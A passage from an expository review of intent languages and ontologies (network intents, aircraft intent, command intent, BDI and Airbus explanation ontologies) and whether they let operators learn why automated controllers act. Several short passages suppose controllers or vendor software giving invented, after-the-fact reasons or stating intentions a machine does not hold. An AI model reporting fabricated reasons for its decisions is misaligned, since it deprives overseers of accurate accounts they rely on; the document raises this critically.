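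How far this reply succeeds depends on where engineers draw the line between the agent and the components below it. If the agent's only decision is to "optimise the routes", and a learned component does the rest, every explanation will end with the goal of optimising the routes, which tells the operator little. Dennis and colleagues observe that people already trust the control system in many of the situations that interest them, so the agent's decisions are the main worry. That may well be true of a satellite's thrusters, whose behaviour engineers can describe with equations. It is much less convincing when the lower level is a learned controller whose choices the operator has reason to question. Moving such choices up to the agent also has a drawback, since engineers often trained the controller because nobody could write good rules for the task.

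## Languages for stating intent to communications networks

A network company can usually describe the result it wants even if it cannot write good rules for routing its traffic. Standards bodies have developed languages in which a person states that result, called an intent, and the system works out the settings. These languages also define the reports the system sends back, so they affect how much an operator can learn about an automated network.

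### From settings to outcomes

Network companies traditionally configured their equipment one device at a time. Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues argue in *Intent-Based Networking* (RFC 9315, 2022) that this no longer works, because the settings have to be consistent across the whole network and with the needs of the services that use it, and some changes have to take effect in under a second. The document comes from a research group on network management and is not an official Internet standard.

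Their definition of intent covers operational goals and outcomes but not the means of achieving them. One example is to keep a certain customer's traffic off a particular vendor's equipment, even if service suffers. An instruction to raise an alert when the load on a link passes a threshold does not count, because it is a rule that ties an action to an event. An instruction to set up a private connection from A to B over path P does not count either, because it already specifies the path.

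Unlike MYCIN's tetracycline rule, which gave an instruction without its purpose, an intent states the purpose. But it does not show how the system got from that purpose to a particular action. Clemm and colleagues touch on this when they compare rule-based management to expert systems and intent-based systems to learning systems, noting that explaining what a learning system does raises different challenges.

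The life cycle of an intent has two halves. In fulfilment, the operator enters the intent, perhaps through a dialogue that fills in missing details, and the system translates it into a course of action and configures the devices. In assurance, the system monitors the network, compares its behaviour with the intent, and reports the outcome in terms that the operator can relate to her request. An intent stays in force until she changes or withdraws it, so the system also has to watch for intent drift, in which a network that once satisfied the intent gradually stops doing so.

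This cycle has two control loops. The inner loop measures the network, compares it with the intent and adjusts the configuration without a person. The outer loop includes the operator, who reads the reports and revises her intent. In the running example, the controller moves the video to the southern route in the inner loop, and the operator sees only what reaches the outer loop. Clemm and colleagues list explainability as an important function of intent-based networks, but no step in their life cycle produces an explanation of a decision. The closest step is the opening dialogue, where the system may explain the trade-offs of a request before carrying it out.

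### The TM Forum Intent Ontology

TM Forum, an industry association of telecommunications companies, has developed a formal ontology for intents and approved version 3.6.0 on 30 August 2024 (TM Forum, 2024). The ontology uses the Resource Description Framework (RDF), which expresses every fact as a three-part statement, such as "this expectation / has target / the video service". Software from different vendors can read these statements if it uses the same vocabulary.

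*TIO-SHACL* (Martins, Mokrushin and Orlic, 2026) reports that the ontology has 15 modules, with 87 classes, 109 properties and 72 functions. Three modules cover the common model of an intent, the management of intents, and intent specifications. Another six provide the elements used to write conditions: function definitions, arithmetic, sets, logical operators, quantities with units, and metrics. The remaining six are extensions for validity, guarantees, probing, proposals of a best intent, preferences among outcomes, and utility. Only TM Forum's *Intent Common Model* is mandatory, meaning that every component that manages intents must support at least one version of it.

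The common model has four main classes. An *intent* contains the whole request. An *expectation* is one requirement within it, a *target* is the service or resource the expectation applies to, and a *report* carries the feedback. Expectations come in three kinds. A delivery expectation requires a service to exist, a property expectation sets limits on its performance, and a reporting expectation requires information about it.

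Suppose the network company in the running example offers a video service between the two cities. Martins and colleagues give a sample intent for a video service with one condition, a throughput of at least 320 kilobits per second. With an added latency limit of 40 milliseconds, the intent would contain:

- a delivery expectation, which asks for a video service from the company's catalogue;
- a property expectation with the same target and two conditions, *atLeast(lastValue(Throughput), 320 kbps)* and *atMost(lastValue(Latency), 40 ms)*;
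- a reporting expectation, which asks for a report on both measurements.

The function *lastValue* fetches the most recent measurement, so one bad reading is enough to fail a condition. The logical operator *allOf* requires both conditions to hold. If the property expectation used *anyOf* instead, it would succeed whenever either condition held, and the video could be badly delayed without the report showing a failure. Other operators and functions can require an exact match or a value between two limits.

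### The same request in the 3GPP model

3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that specifies mobile networks, defines its own model in the specification TS 28.312. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published the April 2026 edition as *Management and orchestration; Intent driven management services for mobile networks*. In this model, an intent also consists of expectations. Each expectation concerns an object, such as a service or part of a network, and lists targets for it. Each target has a name, a condition and a value or range of values.

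A context has the same three-part form but gives the circumstances in which a target applies. In one of ETSI's examples, the rate of failed handovers between cells must stay below 2 per cent when the load is above 80 per cent. The specification keeps contexts separate from targets so that a system does not treat the high load as a goal.

| Part of the video request | TM Forum ontology | 3GPP model |
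|---|---|---|
| Which service? | Target: the video service | Expectation object: the video service |
| How much throughput? | Condition: at least 320 kbps | Target: throughput, at least, 320 kbps |
| How much latency? | Condition: at most 40 ms | Target: latency, at most, 40 ms |
| When does the limit apply? | Validity extension | Context: time of day, between, 18:00 and 23:00 |

The table also shows that "target" means the service in one model and the required value in the other. An annex to TS 28.312 maps the two models onto each other. An operator who works with equipment built to both models would need that mapping, or software that applies it, to compare reports about "targets" safely.

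ETSI requires that an intent be measurable from network data but does not prescribe how a system fulfils it, noting that the internal implementation "will however not be standardized". Vendors are therefore free to compete and to use rules, learned models or both, so two products can accept the same video intent, choose different routes and follow the specification equally well.

### The report when latency fails

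At 6:40, the controller moves the video to the southern route. Throughput remains above 320 kilobits per second, but latency rises to 46 milliseconds because the route is longer. The operator receives a report.

ETSI describes six kinds of report information. Fulfilment information gives the status of the whole intent, of each expectation and of each target, and may include the values achieved. Conflict information identifies clashes between intents, expectations or targets and suggests solutions, such as changing or deleting an intent. A feasibility check indicates whether the system could satisfy the intent. The other kinds cover exploration of possible intents in advance, negotiation during fulfilment, and utility, which is the result of formulas that score an outcome. The operator can also set conditions for receiving a report. For example, she can request one only when a target has failed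 and the measured value has stayed the same for a certain period, so that she doesn't get a message about every brief spike.

The report on the video service would answer some of her questions:

| The operator's question | Answer available from the report |
|---|---|
| Does the network satisfy the intent? | No. It delivers the service and enough throughput, but latency is too high. |
| By how much does it fail? | Latency is 46 ms against a limit of 40 ms, if the report includes achieved values. |
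| Is there a conflict? | Yes, if the system has detected that it cannot satisfy both the video target and the target for voice calls. |
| Could the network satisfy the intent at all? | The feasibility check gives a yes or no, sometimes with details of the parts it cannot satisfy. |
| Why did the controller choose the southern route instead of the usual one? | None of the six kinds, as ETSI describes them, covers this. |

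The conflict information comes closest to answering the last question. If it includes the voice target, the operator can guess that the controller moved the video to protect the voice calls. But several actions may resolve the same conflict, and she wants to know why the controller chose this one. The conflict information does not show why the controller sacrificed video latency instead of voice latency, or why it did not switch on the reserve link.

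Explaining why a target was missed would not answer her question either. If the report added that latency was high because the southern route is longer, that would account for the 46 milliseconds, but she would have even more reason to ask why the controller sent the video that way.

Reasons seem hard to standardise even for the simpler question of feasibility. The 2026 edition allows a detailed feasibility report to list the expectations or targets that the system cannot satisfy "and the corresponding reasons". An earlier draft amendment, 3GPP's *Rel 18 CR TS 28.312 Fix editors note in clause 6.2.1.4*, proposed deleting the field for such reasons because nobody had defined its possible values; without agreed values, the field is of little use to software from another vendor.

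The reports in 3GPP's specification have expanded since early 2023. A draft from that time, *Management and orchestration; Intent driven management services for mobile networks* (2023), had fields for fulfilment but no separate class for reports. By September of that year, *TS 28.312 V18.1.0* (2023) included reports on fulfilment, conflict and feasibility, and the 2026 edition adds exploration, negotiation and utility. Most of these additions help a person and a system agree on a request that the network can satisfy. In a trial described in ETSI's *ZSM PoC 13 Final Report*, for example, the software managing a radio network checked an intent against the resources already in use or reserved, then returned the result with a recommendation. Such a recommendation can help an operator write a better intent, but it does not help her judge a decision that the controller has already made.

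TM Forum's reports have a similar structure. The sample report in TM Forum's *Figure I.03* (2022), written in an older version of the syntax, identifies the intent's owner and its handler, the system responsible for fulfilling it. It also contains a timestamp, the intent's current state and a separate report on each of five expectations. The intent called for a service and a slice, a logical network running on shared equipment, without naming particular ones. The handler selected suitable resources, which the report identifies. From this sample, an operator can learn which slice the handler chose and that it matches the catalogue description, but not why the handler passed over any other slices that also matched.

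### What the system knows and does not report

A system may have much of the missing information. In *Intent-Driven Management for Multi-Vertical End-to-End Network Slicing Services*, Xie, Gomes and colleagues propose a handler that measures the network, identifies any issues, generates possible solutions, evaluates them and carries out the best one. Several software agents may propose solutions to the same issue. During evaluation, the handler predicts the effects of each solution, possibly in a simulated copy of the network, and checks whether an action that satisfies one intent would break another.

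A log of the third and fourth stages would contain most of what a contrastive explanation needs. If the operator asked why the video was not on the usual route, the software could retrieve that route and the predicted queue that counted against it. Winikoff asks for such a record of alternatives. In Xie and colleagues' design, however, the handler hides all implementation details from the intent's owner.

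Their example shows how this can conceal the reason for a decision. Customers from entertainment, a port and the car industry submit three business intents. The system combines them into a service intent that specifies six slices, but the service layer sets up only four, two of them shared, because six separate slices would be wasteful. A video customer whose picture deteriorates may want to know why she is sharing a slice. The reason is cost, which her intent does not mention.

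ETSI's energy-saving case has the same gap. A company specifies a maximum energy consumption for the radio network in an area, along with the data speeds and latency that users should get. The system works out the best balance between energy use and performance and takes the necessary energy-saving actions. Under ETSI's requirements, the company receives the fulfilment status and the values achieved, such as the energy used and the connection speeds. The requirements do not make the system report how it balanced energy use against performance, even though ETSI cites the ability to find that balance as a reason to use intents.

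### Checking that an intent makes sense

Errors in an intent also affect the report that comes back. RDF itself does not reject misspellings, because it lets anyone introduce a new term. If an engineer types "taget" instead of "target", the software treats the misspelling as a new relation and the expectation has no target.

Martins and colleagues, who work at the equipment maker Ericsson, wrote a set of validation rules for version 3.6.0 of the ontology. They used the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), a web standard for checking RDF data. Besides misspelt terms, the rules catch three errors that could easily occur in the video intent:

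- *An undeclared metric.* If nobody has declared throughput to be a metric whose values are quantities, *lastValue* cannot accept it, and the comparison with 320 kilobits per second fails too.
- *A missing logical operator.* Without *allOf* or a similar operator, the intent lists things but gives the system nothing to evaluate as true or false.
- *A condition in the wrong place.* An engineer may attach the latency limit directly to the intent, when it belongs inside a property expectation that has a target.

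The error messages are fairly helpful. For the misplaced condition, the message advises the engineer to wrap it in a property expectation.

Martins and colleagues tested the rules on 133 short files, of which 67 were valid and 66 contained deliberate errors. Every file produced the expected result. They also compared three validation programs, which at first disagreed in 32 cases because one program required explicit type declarations that the other two did not. Adding declarations to 36 of the test files removed the disagreements. Checks took between one and about four seconds on average, depending on the program, which is acceptable when a person is entering an intent.

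Martins and colleagues refined the rules against a growing collection of these same files, so the perfect score mainly shows that the rules are consistent with the tests. It does not show what share of mistakes the rules would catch in intents written by working network engineers.

The rules also cannot detect when an operator's request differs from what she wanted. If she typed 400 milliseconds instead of 40, the intent would presumably pass. The report would then list the latency of 46 milliseconds as a success, and she might not notice the problem until viewers complained. Validation is still useful, because the system cannot reliably report whether a condition holds if it cannot evaluate that condition.

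### A security ontology that records alternatives

A recent security extension of the TM Forum ontology, TR292I version 4.0.0, comes much closer to explaining a choice. Abdelrazek, Ertas and Silva (2026) present it in *A Standardized Ontology for Intent-Based Security Management in Autonomous Networks*. It has classes for the assets that need protection, the points where an attacker could reach them, and the capabilities available to prevent, detect or mitigate attacks. Each capability can carry a record of the burden it places on the network, such as extra latency or processor use.

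Abdelrazek and colleagues work through an example of a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a base station with requests so that it cannot serve its users, in this case industrial drones. The intent requires the network to neutralise any attack within 50 milliseconds while adding no more than 20 milliseconds of latency. The ontology lists two countermeasures for this kind of attack. Deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of the traffic, takes 10 milliseconds to work but adds 35 milliseconds of latency. Throttling, which limits the rate of requests, takes 30 milliseconds and adds 15. The system queries the ontology for both options, rejects inspection because it exceeds the latency limit, and applies throttling.

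The selection rule is explicit. From the set *C* of available countermeasures, the system chooses

*c*\* = arg min *T*(*c*), subject to *T*(*c*) ≤ *P* and *I*(*c*, *r*) ≤ *V*(*r*) for every resource *r*,

where *T*(*c*) is the time that countermeasure *c* takes to work, *P* is the longest time allowed, *I*(*c*, *r*) is its cost to resource *r*, and *V*(*r*) is the highest cost allowed. In words, it takes the fastest countermeasure that stays within all the limits.

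If an operator asked why the system had throttled requests instead of inspecting packets, software could compute the answer that inspection would have added 35 milliseconds of latency, exceeding her limit of 20. This answer meets Lipton's difference condition in the operator's own terms, since she set the limit. Abdelrazek and colleagues do not present the ontology as a source of explanations, but the figures it stores, such as added latency, would make them possible.

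The evidence for the design is thin, however, because the case is a paper walkthrough with invented figures and nobody ran it on a network. The system's answer also depends on the figures recorded for each countermeasure, such as the delay it adds. If a vendor recorded a delay of 35 milliseconds for packet inspection and the true delay on this network was 12, the system would reject the better option and give the wrong delay as its reason. Abdelrazek and colleagues leave to future work the automatic resolution of conflicts between separate intents, such as the conflict between the voice and video intents.

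A further weakness is that the ontology records how long each countermeasure takes and how much latency it adds, but the rule for choosing between them is in the software that uses the ontology. Another vendor's software could read the same records and choose the countermeasure that adds the least latency. It would also choose throttling, which adds 15 milliseconds rather than 35, but for a different reason. If a third countermeasure became available that took 40 milliseconds and added 5 milliseconds of latency, the first system would stay with throttling because it is faster, and the second would switch. An operator who had inferred the wrong rule from the records would be surprised by the system's choice. To explain its choice, a system needs to report the rule it used as well as the figures.

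### Whether a shared ontology makes a network explainable

An intent report arguably helps the operator because it uses the vocabulary of her request, so she does not have to translate packet counts into the promises the company made to its customers. TM Forum's *IG1358 Intent Based Operation User Guide v1.0.0* (2024) describes programming interfaces updated to carry both intents and reports, which should allow different vendors' systems to exchange them.

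A chain of intents can also supply some of the reasons for a decision. In Xie and colleagues' design, a handler that receives a business intent may issue a service intent, and the layer below may issue intents for particular resources. By following this chain upwards, software could report that a slice exists to serve the video contract, much as Winikoff's algorithm collects desires from the goals above an action. The chain is less tidy than a goal-plan tree because a single service intent may combine the requirements of several customers. It also omits the beliefs and preferences that led the handler to choose one option over another.

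Operators can narrow the gap by specifying more in the intent. In one example from Clemm and colleagues, the operator asks the network to maximise its utilisation, even if this increases latency and packet loss, unless service has become at least 20 per cent worse than its historical average. If the operator had also specified that voice takes priority over video when the two conflict, the report of a conflict would explain much more. The preference and utility modules are meant for this kind of guidance. But nobody can anticipate every trade-off, and an intent that settled all of them would be close to the detailed rules that intents were meant to replace.

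On balance, the objection that these languages describe the request and the result, but not the decision between them, is correct for the standard reports but less convincing for ontologies in general. TR292I shows that an ontology can hold rejected options and their costs, and TM Forum's design allows an extension that records why a handler rejected each one. A handler that applies an explicit selection rule could fill in this record automatically. But the vendor of a learned controller could be tempted to add software that invents a plausible reason afterwards. Validation rules like those of Martins and colleagues would accept the invented reason as long as it used the right terms.

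## Languages and ontologies of intent for aircraft, robots and software agents

Network intents are sent mainly from a person to a machine, which reports back the outcome. Engineers in aviation, military robotics and agent programming have proposed languages in which a machine can also state what it is going to do, and in some cases why. The proposals differ in who communicates with whom, what they can express, whether they can include reasons, and how thoroughly they have been tested.

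### Offers, acceptances and their overlap

The most general proposal is Promise Theory, which Mark Burgess introduced in 2004 to describe CFEngine, software that manages data centres through autonomous programs. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) applies the theory to mixed groups of people and machines. Its agents can be people, programs or door handles. Agents cannot see inside one another, so they depend on what others signal and what they observe. A promise is an intention that one agent has shared with another, and the basic rule is that an agent can promise only its own behaviour.

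Communication takes two promises. A sender *S* offers something to a receiver *R*, and *R* promises to accept it:

*S* —(+*b*ˢ)→ *R*

*R* —(−*b*ᴿ)→ *S*

The plus sign marks an offer, the minus sign marks an acceptance, and *b* is the content of each promise. Only the overlap, *b*ˢ ∩ *b*ᴿ, passes from one agent to the other. For example, if an aircraft offers its route, its speed and the point where it will start to descend to a ground program that can only read routes, the program receives only the route, however accurate the other information is.

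Burgess uses "imposition" for an attempt to make a receiver act on something it has not promised to accept, and he expects impositions to work badly. An operator's intent is an imposition if the controller cannot read all of it.

The overlap depends on vocabulary. In one of Burgess's examples, a command language has the words SEND, RECEIVE, SEEK, FORWARD and BACK, and another has PUT, GET and APPEND. PUT corresponds to SEND and GET to RECEIVE, while APPEND takes three words, SEEK, FORWARD and SEND. Anything in the second language can be translated into the first, but not the reverse, because words such as BACK have no counterpart in the second.

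Burgess describes a trade-off that applies to every language of this kind. A small vocabulary can give each word an exact meaning, but it cannot express much, and a receiver who does not understand a word gains nothing from hearing it again. A large vocabulary lets the sender explain further, but the extra words may contradict the earlier ones or mean something different to the receiver. Burgess supports this with examples rather than measurements, but the trade-off is useful for judging the other proposals.

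### Stating how an aircraft will fly

The Aircraft Intent Description Language (AIDL) is one of the smaller and more precise intent languages. Air traffic software on the ground has to predict where each aircraft will be, but a filed flight plan omits much of what determines this, such as the speed of the descent. Researchers at Boeing developed AIDL so that aircraft and ground systems could exchange the missing details. "Aircraft intent" here means the sequence of operations that will guide the aircraft. It describes what the aircraft and its crew intend to do, whereas a network intent is a request.

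González-Arribas, Soler and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Optimal Flight Planning based on the Aircraft Intent Description Language*, describe five groups of instructions:

- *Set* instructions move something to a new position, such as lowering the landing gear (SLG).
- *Law* instructions control a quantity by a formula or target, such as flying at a given Mach number (SL).
- *Hold* instructions keep a quantity constant, such as the current rate of climb (HVS).
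- *Open loop* instructions describe the pilot moving a control directly, such as pushing the throttle forward (OLT).
- *Track* instructions keep the aircraft on a path in space, such as the line between two radio beacons (TLP).

The grammar arranges these instructions in six parallel threads, with exactly one instruction active in each thread at any time. There are six because the model of the aircraft has six degrees of freedom, and each instruction fixes one of them. A moment during an approach to land might look like this:

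| Thread | Active instruction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral | TLP | Follow the path between two beacons |
| First longitudinal | SL | Fly at a given speed |
| Second longitudinal | HVS | Keep the present rate of descent |
| Landing gear | SLG | Lower the landing gear |
| High lift | A Hold instruction | Leave the flaps as they are |
| Speed brakes | A Hold instruction | Leave the speed brakes as they are |

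Triggers connect one instruction to the next within a thread. For example, reaching 3,000 feet could trigger SLG, which would end when the gear is down according to the aircraft model. If the six active instructions are compatible, the equations of motion have a single solution, so two programs with the same aircraft model and wind data should calculate the same flight path.

The language has no instruction for stating a purpose. HVS commits the aircraft to a rate of descent, but a controller cannot tell from it whether the crew chose that rate to save fuel, to meet a height restriction or to get below bad weather. González-Arribas and colleagues extend AIDL with software that finds the best sequence of instructions for a stated objective, such as the least fuel or time. That objective would be a reason for the whole plan and would be easy to send with the instructions, but none of the five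 groups of instructions can express it.

An action's trigger sometimes gives a clue to the reason for it. *Mallard*, an air traffic control program in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), stores each aircraft's plan as a hierarchy of manoeuvres tied to conditions. A plan might require an aircraft to turn once it is more than five nautical miles to the side of another, whereas a conventional plan would give a clock time. The main advantage is that the plan remains correct if wind delays the aircraft. A person reading the plan can also see that the turn had to wait for the other aircraft, but not why the aircraft has to turn.

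Konyak, Doucett and colleagues (2009), in *Improving Ground-Based Trajectory Prediction through Communication of Aircraft Intent*, tested AIDL on a single flight, the descent of a Boeing 737 into Denver. The flight included a detour and a starting point for the descent that ground software could not predict. Without AIDL, the root mean square error of the predictions was as high as 18 nautical miles to the side, 11,000 feet in height and 70 seconds in time. With AIDL, the errors fell to 0.3 nautical miles, 170 feet and 6 seconds.

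The improvement is very large, but the comparison favoured AIDL. Konyak and colleagues had no data from the flight computer, so they reconstructed the intent afterwards from air traffic messages and the crew's notes, which included the exact point where the descent began. They also deleted the detour message from the data for the ordinary prediction programs, to imitate a detour that a controller had given only by voice. The experiment therefore measures how much it helps to know what the aircraft did, and a statement made in advance would probably help less. An intent sent before the descent could not have included the crew's corrections after a sudden change of wind on this flight, when they fell 12 knots below their target speed, added power, then overshot by 14 knots and used the speed brakes.

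### Passing a purpose down the chain of command

A list of manoeuvres is enough for ground software, but a soldier or robot whose orders no longer fit the situation needs to know their purpose. Armies provide this in a "commander's intent", a short written statement of an operation's purpose, key tasks and conditions for success. It uses ordinary language, so it is at the large end of Burgess's trade-off.

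People often misread a commander's statement of intent. *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017) describes a field experiment in which battalion commanders wrote orders containing such statements, and company commanders based their own orders on them. The experimenter then changed the situation, for example by making a company's mission impossible while leaving the higher goal within reach. The battalion commanders judged that only 17 of the 32 responses matched their intent, and six of those 17 were poor matches. How long the two officers had worked together made no significant difference. In some cases they disagreed about the meaning of a key term, such as "delay".

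These were trained officers with a common doctrine, so a robot that receives the same statements is unlikely to do better through language skills alone. Holder also reports a more encouraging experiment, which compared statements that prescribed particular actions with statements that gave priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost. The priorities improved both shared interpretation and the ability to adapt. An operator also needs to know a machine's priorities when she asks why it chose one acceptable action over another, which suggests that it is worth having operators and machines state their priorities to each other.

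In *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, McDermott and Folds (2022) propose a more structured language for people and machines that work in a hierarchy. They call it RECITAL, after its three parts: rules of engagement, commander's intent and transfer of authority. The rules limit what a person or machine may do, and a transfer of authority determines which of them may decide. A statement of intent contains an order, its purpose, the actions, their effects, the desired end state, and "expressives", which convey anything else about what the commander wants. McDermott and Folds argue that organisations usually send intent, rules and authority separately, and that this is a common cause of failure.

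They illustrate the structure with the navigation app Waze. The driver states her intent by choosing, say, the fastest route. Pressing "start" is her order, which transfers authority over the route to the app. If other drivers report an accident ahead, the app can return the decision to her. She can simply accept the new route, look at where the accident is, or read the other drivers' comments. These layers of detail suit an operator with little time, and here they also contain the reason for the proposed change.

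In RECITAL, a reason mostly means the purpose of an order, which explains to a subordinate why a superior wants something done. If a machine chooses among several actions that the rules permit, the six elements have no obvious place for the options it rejected. RECITAL also records who has authority for an action. McDermott and Folds describe a Tesla driver who turns off the setting that requires her to confirm lane changes, which transfers authority for them to the car. If the car later changes lanes, the record of authority shows that it was allowed to do so on its own, but not why it did so at that moment.

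### Recording a decision as beliefs, desires and intentions

An ontology that Italian researchers built for BDI agents does represent the agent's own reasons. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) defines 22 classes and 71 relations between them, in the same three-part RDF format as the TM Forum ontology. A belief can *motivate* a desire and *support* an intention. An intention *fulfils* a desire and *specifies* a plan, and the plan *addresses* a goal. A goal describes a wanted state of affairs and does not belong to any agent's mind, so several agents can share one. A separate class, *Justification*, holds the evidence or rationale for any belief, desire or intention.

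One of their records concerns an agent that receives a message from a banking app at 10:15 in the morning:

| Element | Content | Link to the next element |
|---|---|---|
| World state | Ghadeh has requested $250 | Triggers the process that forms the belief |
| Belief | Ghadeh requested $250 | Motivates the desire and supports the intention |
| Desire | To pay Ghadeh | Triggers the process that forms the intention |
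| Intention | Paying Ghadeh | Fulfils the desire |

Software can use this record to answer the question "why did you intend to pay?" by following the links back to the message. But that answer explains little, because people do not normally pay $250 just because someone asks. The agent was supposed to be deliberating about whether to pay, yet the record contains no justification and no sign that it considered refusing. The record also mistakenly lists the finished intention as a trigger of the process that generated it, which puts the effect before its cause. This error probably went unnoticed because the ontology lets any mental entity trigger a process.

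Zuppiroli and colleagues wrote 18 questions that the ontology must be able to answer, such as which beliefs motivated a desire, and which beliefs and intentions an agent held at a given time. None is about an alternative that the agent rejected. An engineer could record a rejected option as a second plan, but would have to add a way to state why the agent did not choose it. Winikoff's algorithm is better suited to contrastive questions because a goal-plan tree already contains the alternatives.

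The first test used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Zuppiroli and colleagues selected 13 cases from a data set of everyday tasks annotated with times and places, and ran each case with and without the ontology in the prompt. Nine cases tested whether the model detected contradictions. Adding the ontology led the model to find inconsistencies it had otherwise missed in two of these cases, and did not change its conclusions in the other seven. The model recognized both with and without the ontology that nobody can check into a hotel while at home. Only with the ontology did it flag a person buying water filters at work. This does not seem to be a contradiction, since she could order them from her desk.

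In the other four cases, GPT-4o wrote records like the one above, and Zuppiroli and colleagues judged them plausible. They present the whole test as a proof of feasibility and acknowledge that it does not separate the effect of the ontology from the effect of a different prompt. GPT-4o was also describing imaginary agents, so the records show that a language model can fill in the form, but not whether it would do so truthfully about its own decisions.

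The second test ran an early version of the ontology on SEMAS, a platform for agents that follow explicit rules. The software converted about 100,000 RDF statements about Italian scholars and their co-authors into beliefs. The agents then applied rules that depended on these beliefs to find advantageous university affiliations, and the software wrote the conclusions back as RDF. This test is more relevant to an operator because the stored beliefs determined which rules ran. Nobody asked the agents for an explanation, but a program that read the same beliefs and rules could have produced a faithful one.

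### Specifying what a pilot should be told

Engineers who build a cockpit assistant have to decide in advance what kind of explanation it will give. *A User-Centered Ontology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by Bernard, Perello-March and colleagues, offers a vocabulary for writing those requirements. All of them work at Airbus, and they expect aviation authorities such as EASA to demand explainable systems. Human factors specialists use the ontology to tell engineers what is needed, and it also supports the finished system's explanations to a pilot.

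An explanation in this ontology consists of an *explanandum*, the aspect of the system's output that needs explaining, an *explanans*, which explains it, and a *discourse relation* that connects the two. In "the airplane turns right to avoid a cloud", the turn is the explanandum, avoiding the cloud is the explanans, and the relation is "volitional result", which links an action to the effect that someone wanted from it. In "the weather is degrading because atmospheric pressure is decreasing", the relation is a cause that involves nobody's will. The ontology thus separates reasons from causes, much as Malle does, and an engineer can specify which the pilot should get.

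Bernard and colleagues give an example of a true statement with the wrong relation. A pilot who asks why the aircraft is turning right learns nothing useful from being told that its designers made it able to turn right. They advise engineers to find the right relation by working out which question the pilot would have asked. If an assistant recommends diverting to Bordeaux, Toulouse or Agen, she might ask why it prefers Bordeaux to Toulouse. The explanandum is then the preference, which the system has to justify, for example by saying that Bordeaux saves fuel. The ontology is therefore the only one of the five proposals that explicitly provides for a foil.

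They also recommend that requirements avoid relations defined by their effect on the listener, such as convincing her. An engineer can check whether a diversion saves fuel more easily than whether a sentence will build trust. The advice is also good because a system built to convince pilots might do so when it is wrong. Bernard and colleagues report no test of the ontology with engineers writing requirements or with pilots receiving the explanations.

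### How much each vocabulary can carry

| Proposal | Who speaks to whom | What it can express | Place for a reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDL | Aircraft to ground software | Exact manoeuvres and their triggers | None | One real descent, with intent reconstructed afterwards |
| RECITAL | Commanders to people and machines | Orders, rules, authority | Purpose of an order | Illustrations and a prototype interface |
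| BDI Ontology | Agent to other software or an investigator | Beliefs, desires, intentions, plans | Yes, but no provision for rejected options | 13 language-model cases and one agent platform |
| Airbus ontology | System to pilot, as engineers specify | Explanations of a system's output | Yes, including why one option is better | None reported |
| Promise Theory | Any agent to any other | Whatever the two languages share | Only if both have words for it | Worked examples |

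AIDL has the best test result but gives operators the least information, as expected from the trade-off. Its words are exact because each one corresponds to a term in the equations of motion. There is no known equation for purpose, so a language that includes purposes needs another source of precision.

The BDI and Airbus ontologies do this by defining the links between statements and leaving the statements open. Software can check that a justification is attached to an intention, but in the hotel case the justification is an English sentence in a comment field, and no rule in the ontology can test whether it makes sense. Because the small vocabulary covers only the links, the content is still written in the large one and can be misread as easily as a commander's "delay".

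Burgess criticizes ontologies in general, arguing that there are many equally good ways to divide the world into types, that ontologies lack a grammar for combining concepts, and that people have to keep recalibrating them as versions change. His point about grammar seems too strong, because RDF statements do combine, and Zuppiroli and colleagues let a belief about a meeting contain separate beliefs about its time and its room. His point about types is valid, since two standards bodies gave "target" different meanings in their models of the same network intent.

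A common standard would help with that problem because it can give a word the same meaning in different manufacturers' robots. IEEE has published two for robots. IEEE 1872.2 (2021) extends an earlier core ontology for robotics to autonomous robots. IEEE 7007 (2021) provides ontologies for robots that have to follow ethical norms, including one on transparency and accountability.

### When a well-formed statement is false

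A machine can follow every rule of such a language and still state an intention it does not have. For example, AIDL's grammar rejects a plan with only five active instructions but accepts a complete plan that the aircraft will not fly.

*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) treats the radio exchange between pilot and controller as a specification of the intended action, and compares it with surveillance data on what the aircraft did. A mismatch does not necessarily mean that the pilot misstated their intent. The aircraft's collision-avoidance system works independently of the controller and can instruct the pilot to climb or descend at short notice, so a pilot who agreed to descend may have intended to do so and then climbed because the system required it.

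Watching the aircraft confirms an intention much better than it confirms a reason. If the system announces a right turn and the aircraft turns right, the intention was real. But an observer would see the same turn even if the cloud had nothing to do with it. To test the reason, an engineer would have to remove the cloud from the system's inputs, as with the network controller's queue reading. Bernard and colleagues require the explanans to describe actual facts. This would rule out an explanation that cites a nonexistent cloud, but it does much less to rule out one that cites a real cloud that played no part in the decision.

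The BDI Ontology is more useful to an investigator. It separates an agent's beliefs from the state of the world, so a record can show that the agent acted on a false belief, as Winikoff's self-driving car did with the pedestrian. It also separates plans from their execution, so software can compare what the agent intended with what it did. Every belief, desire and intention must have a time, which would make it harder to invent them later. But the published axioms do not require a time for justifications, so a vendor could attach a justification after an accident without breaking a rule.

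RECITAL lets a supervisor check whether an action was permitted, if the rules and transfers of authority are in the same record as the order. This check does not cover the machine's explanation of why it acted, which could be false even if the machine stayed within its authority.

Burgess assumes that agents will sometimes break their promises, and relies on the receiver to check. By analogy with physics, he derives a formula for how often:

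*v* = √(2(*V*ᴿ − *V*ˢ − *risk*)/*ρ*)

Here *v* is the rate of checking, *V*ˢ is how far the receiver trusts the sender to deliver, *V*ᴿ is the receiver's assessment of its own effort in accepting the promise, and *ρ* is a scaling factor. *Risk* is the part of the gap that the receiver decides to tolerate. If the remaining gap becomes four times as large, the receiver should check twice as often. The units are arbitrary, so an operator couldn't use the formula to schedule her checks, but its qualitative implications are sensible. She should check a new controller's statements more often than those of a controller with a long record of accuracy, and she can save effort by accepting some risk.

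Burgess also holds that responsibility lies with the receiver, who could have found another supplier or prepared for failure. This is hard on an operator who has only one controller and did not choose it. He concedes that an agent with no alternative has in effect given up its independence.

In Promise Theory, an agent can make promises only about its own behavior. This rule is useful to operators because many explanations of learned controllers come from a second program that observes the controller and describes its decisions. That program is a separate agent, so it can promise to report the controller's inputs and outputs accurately, but it cannot promise that the controller acted for the reasons the program gives.

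## Tests that trace a learned controller's action to its inputs and rewards

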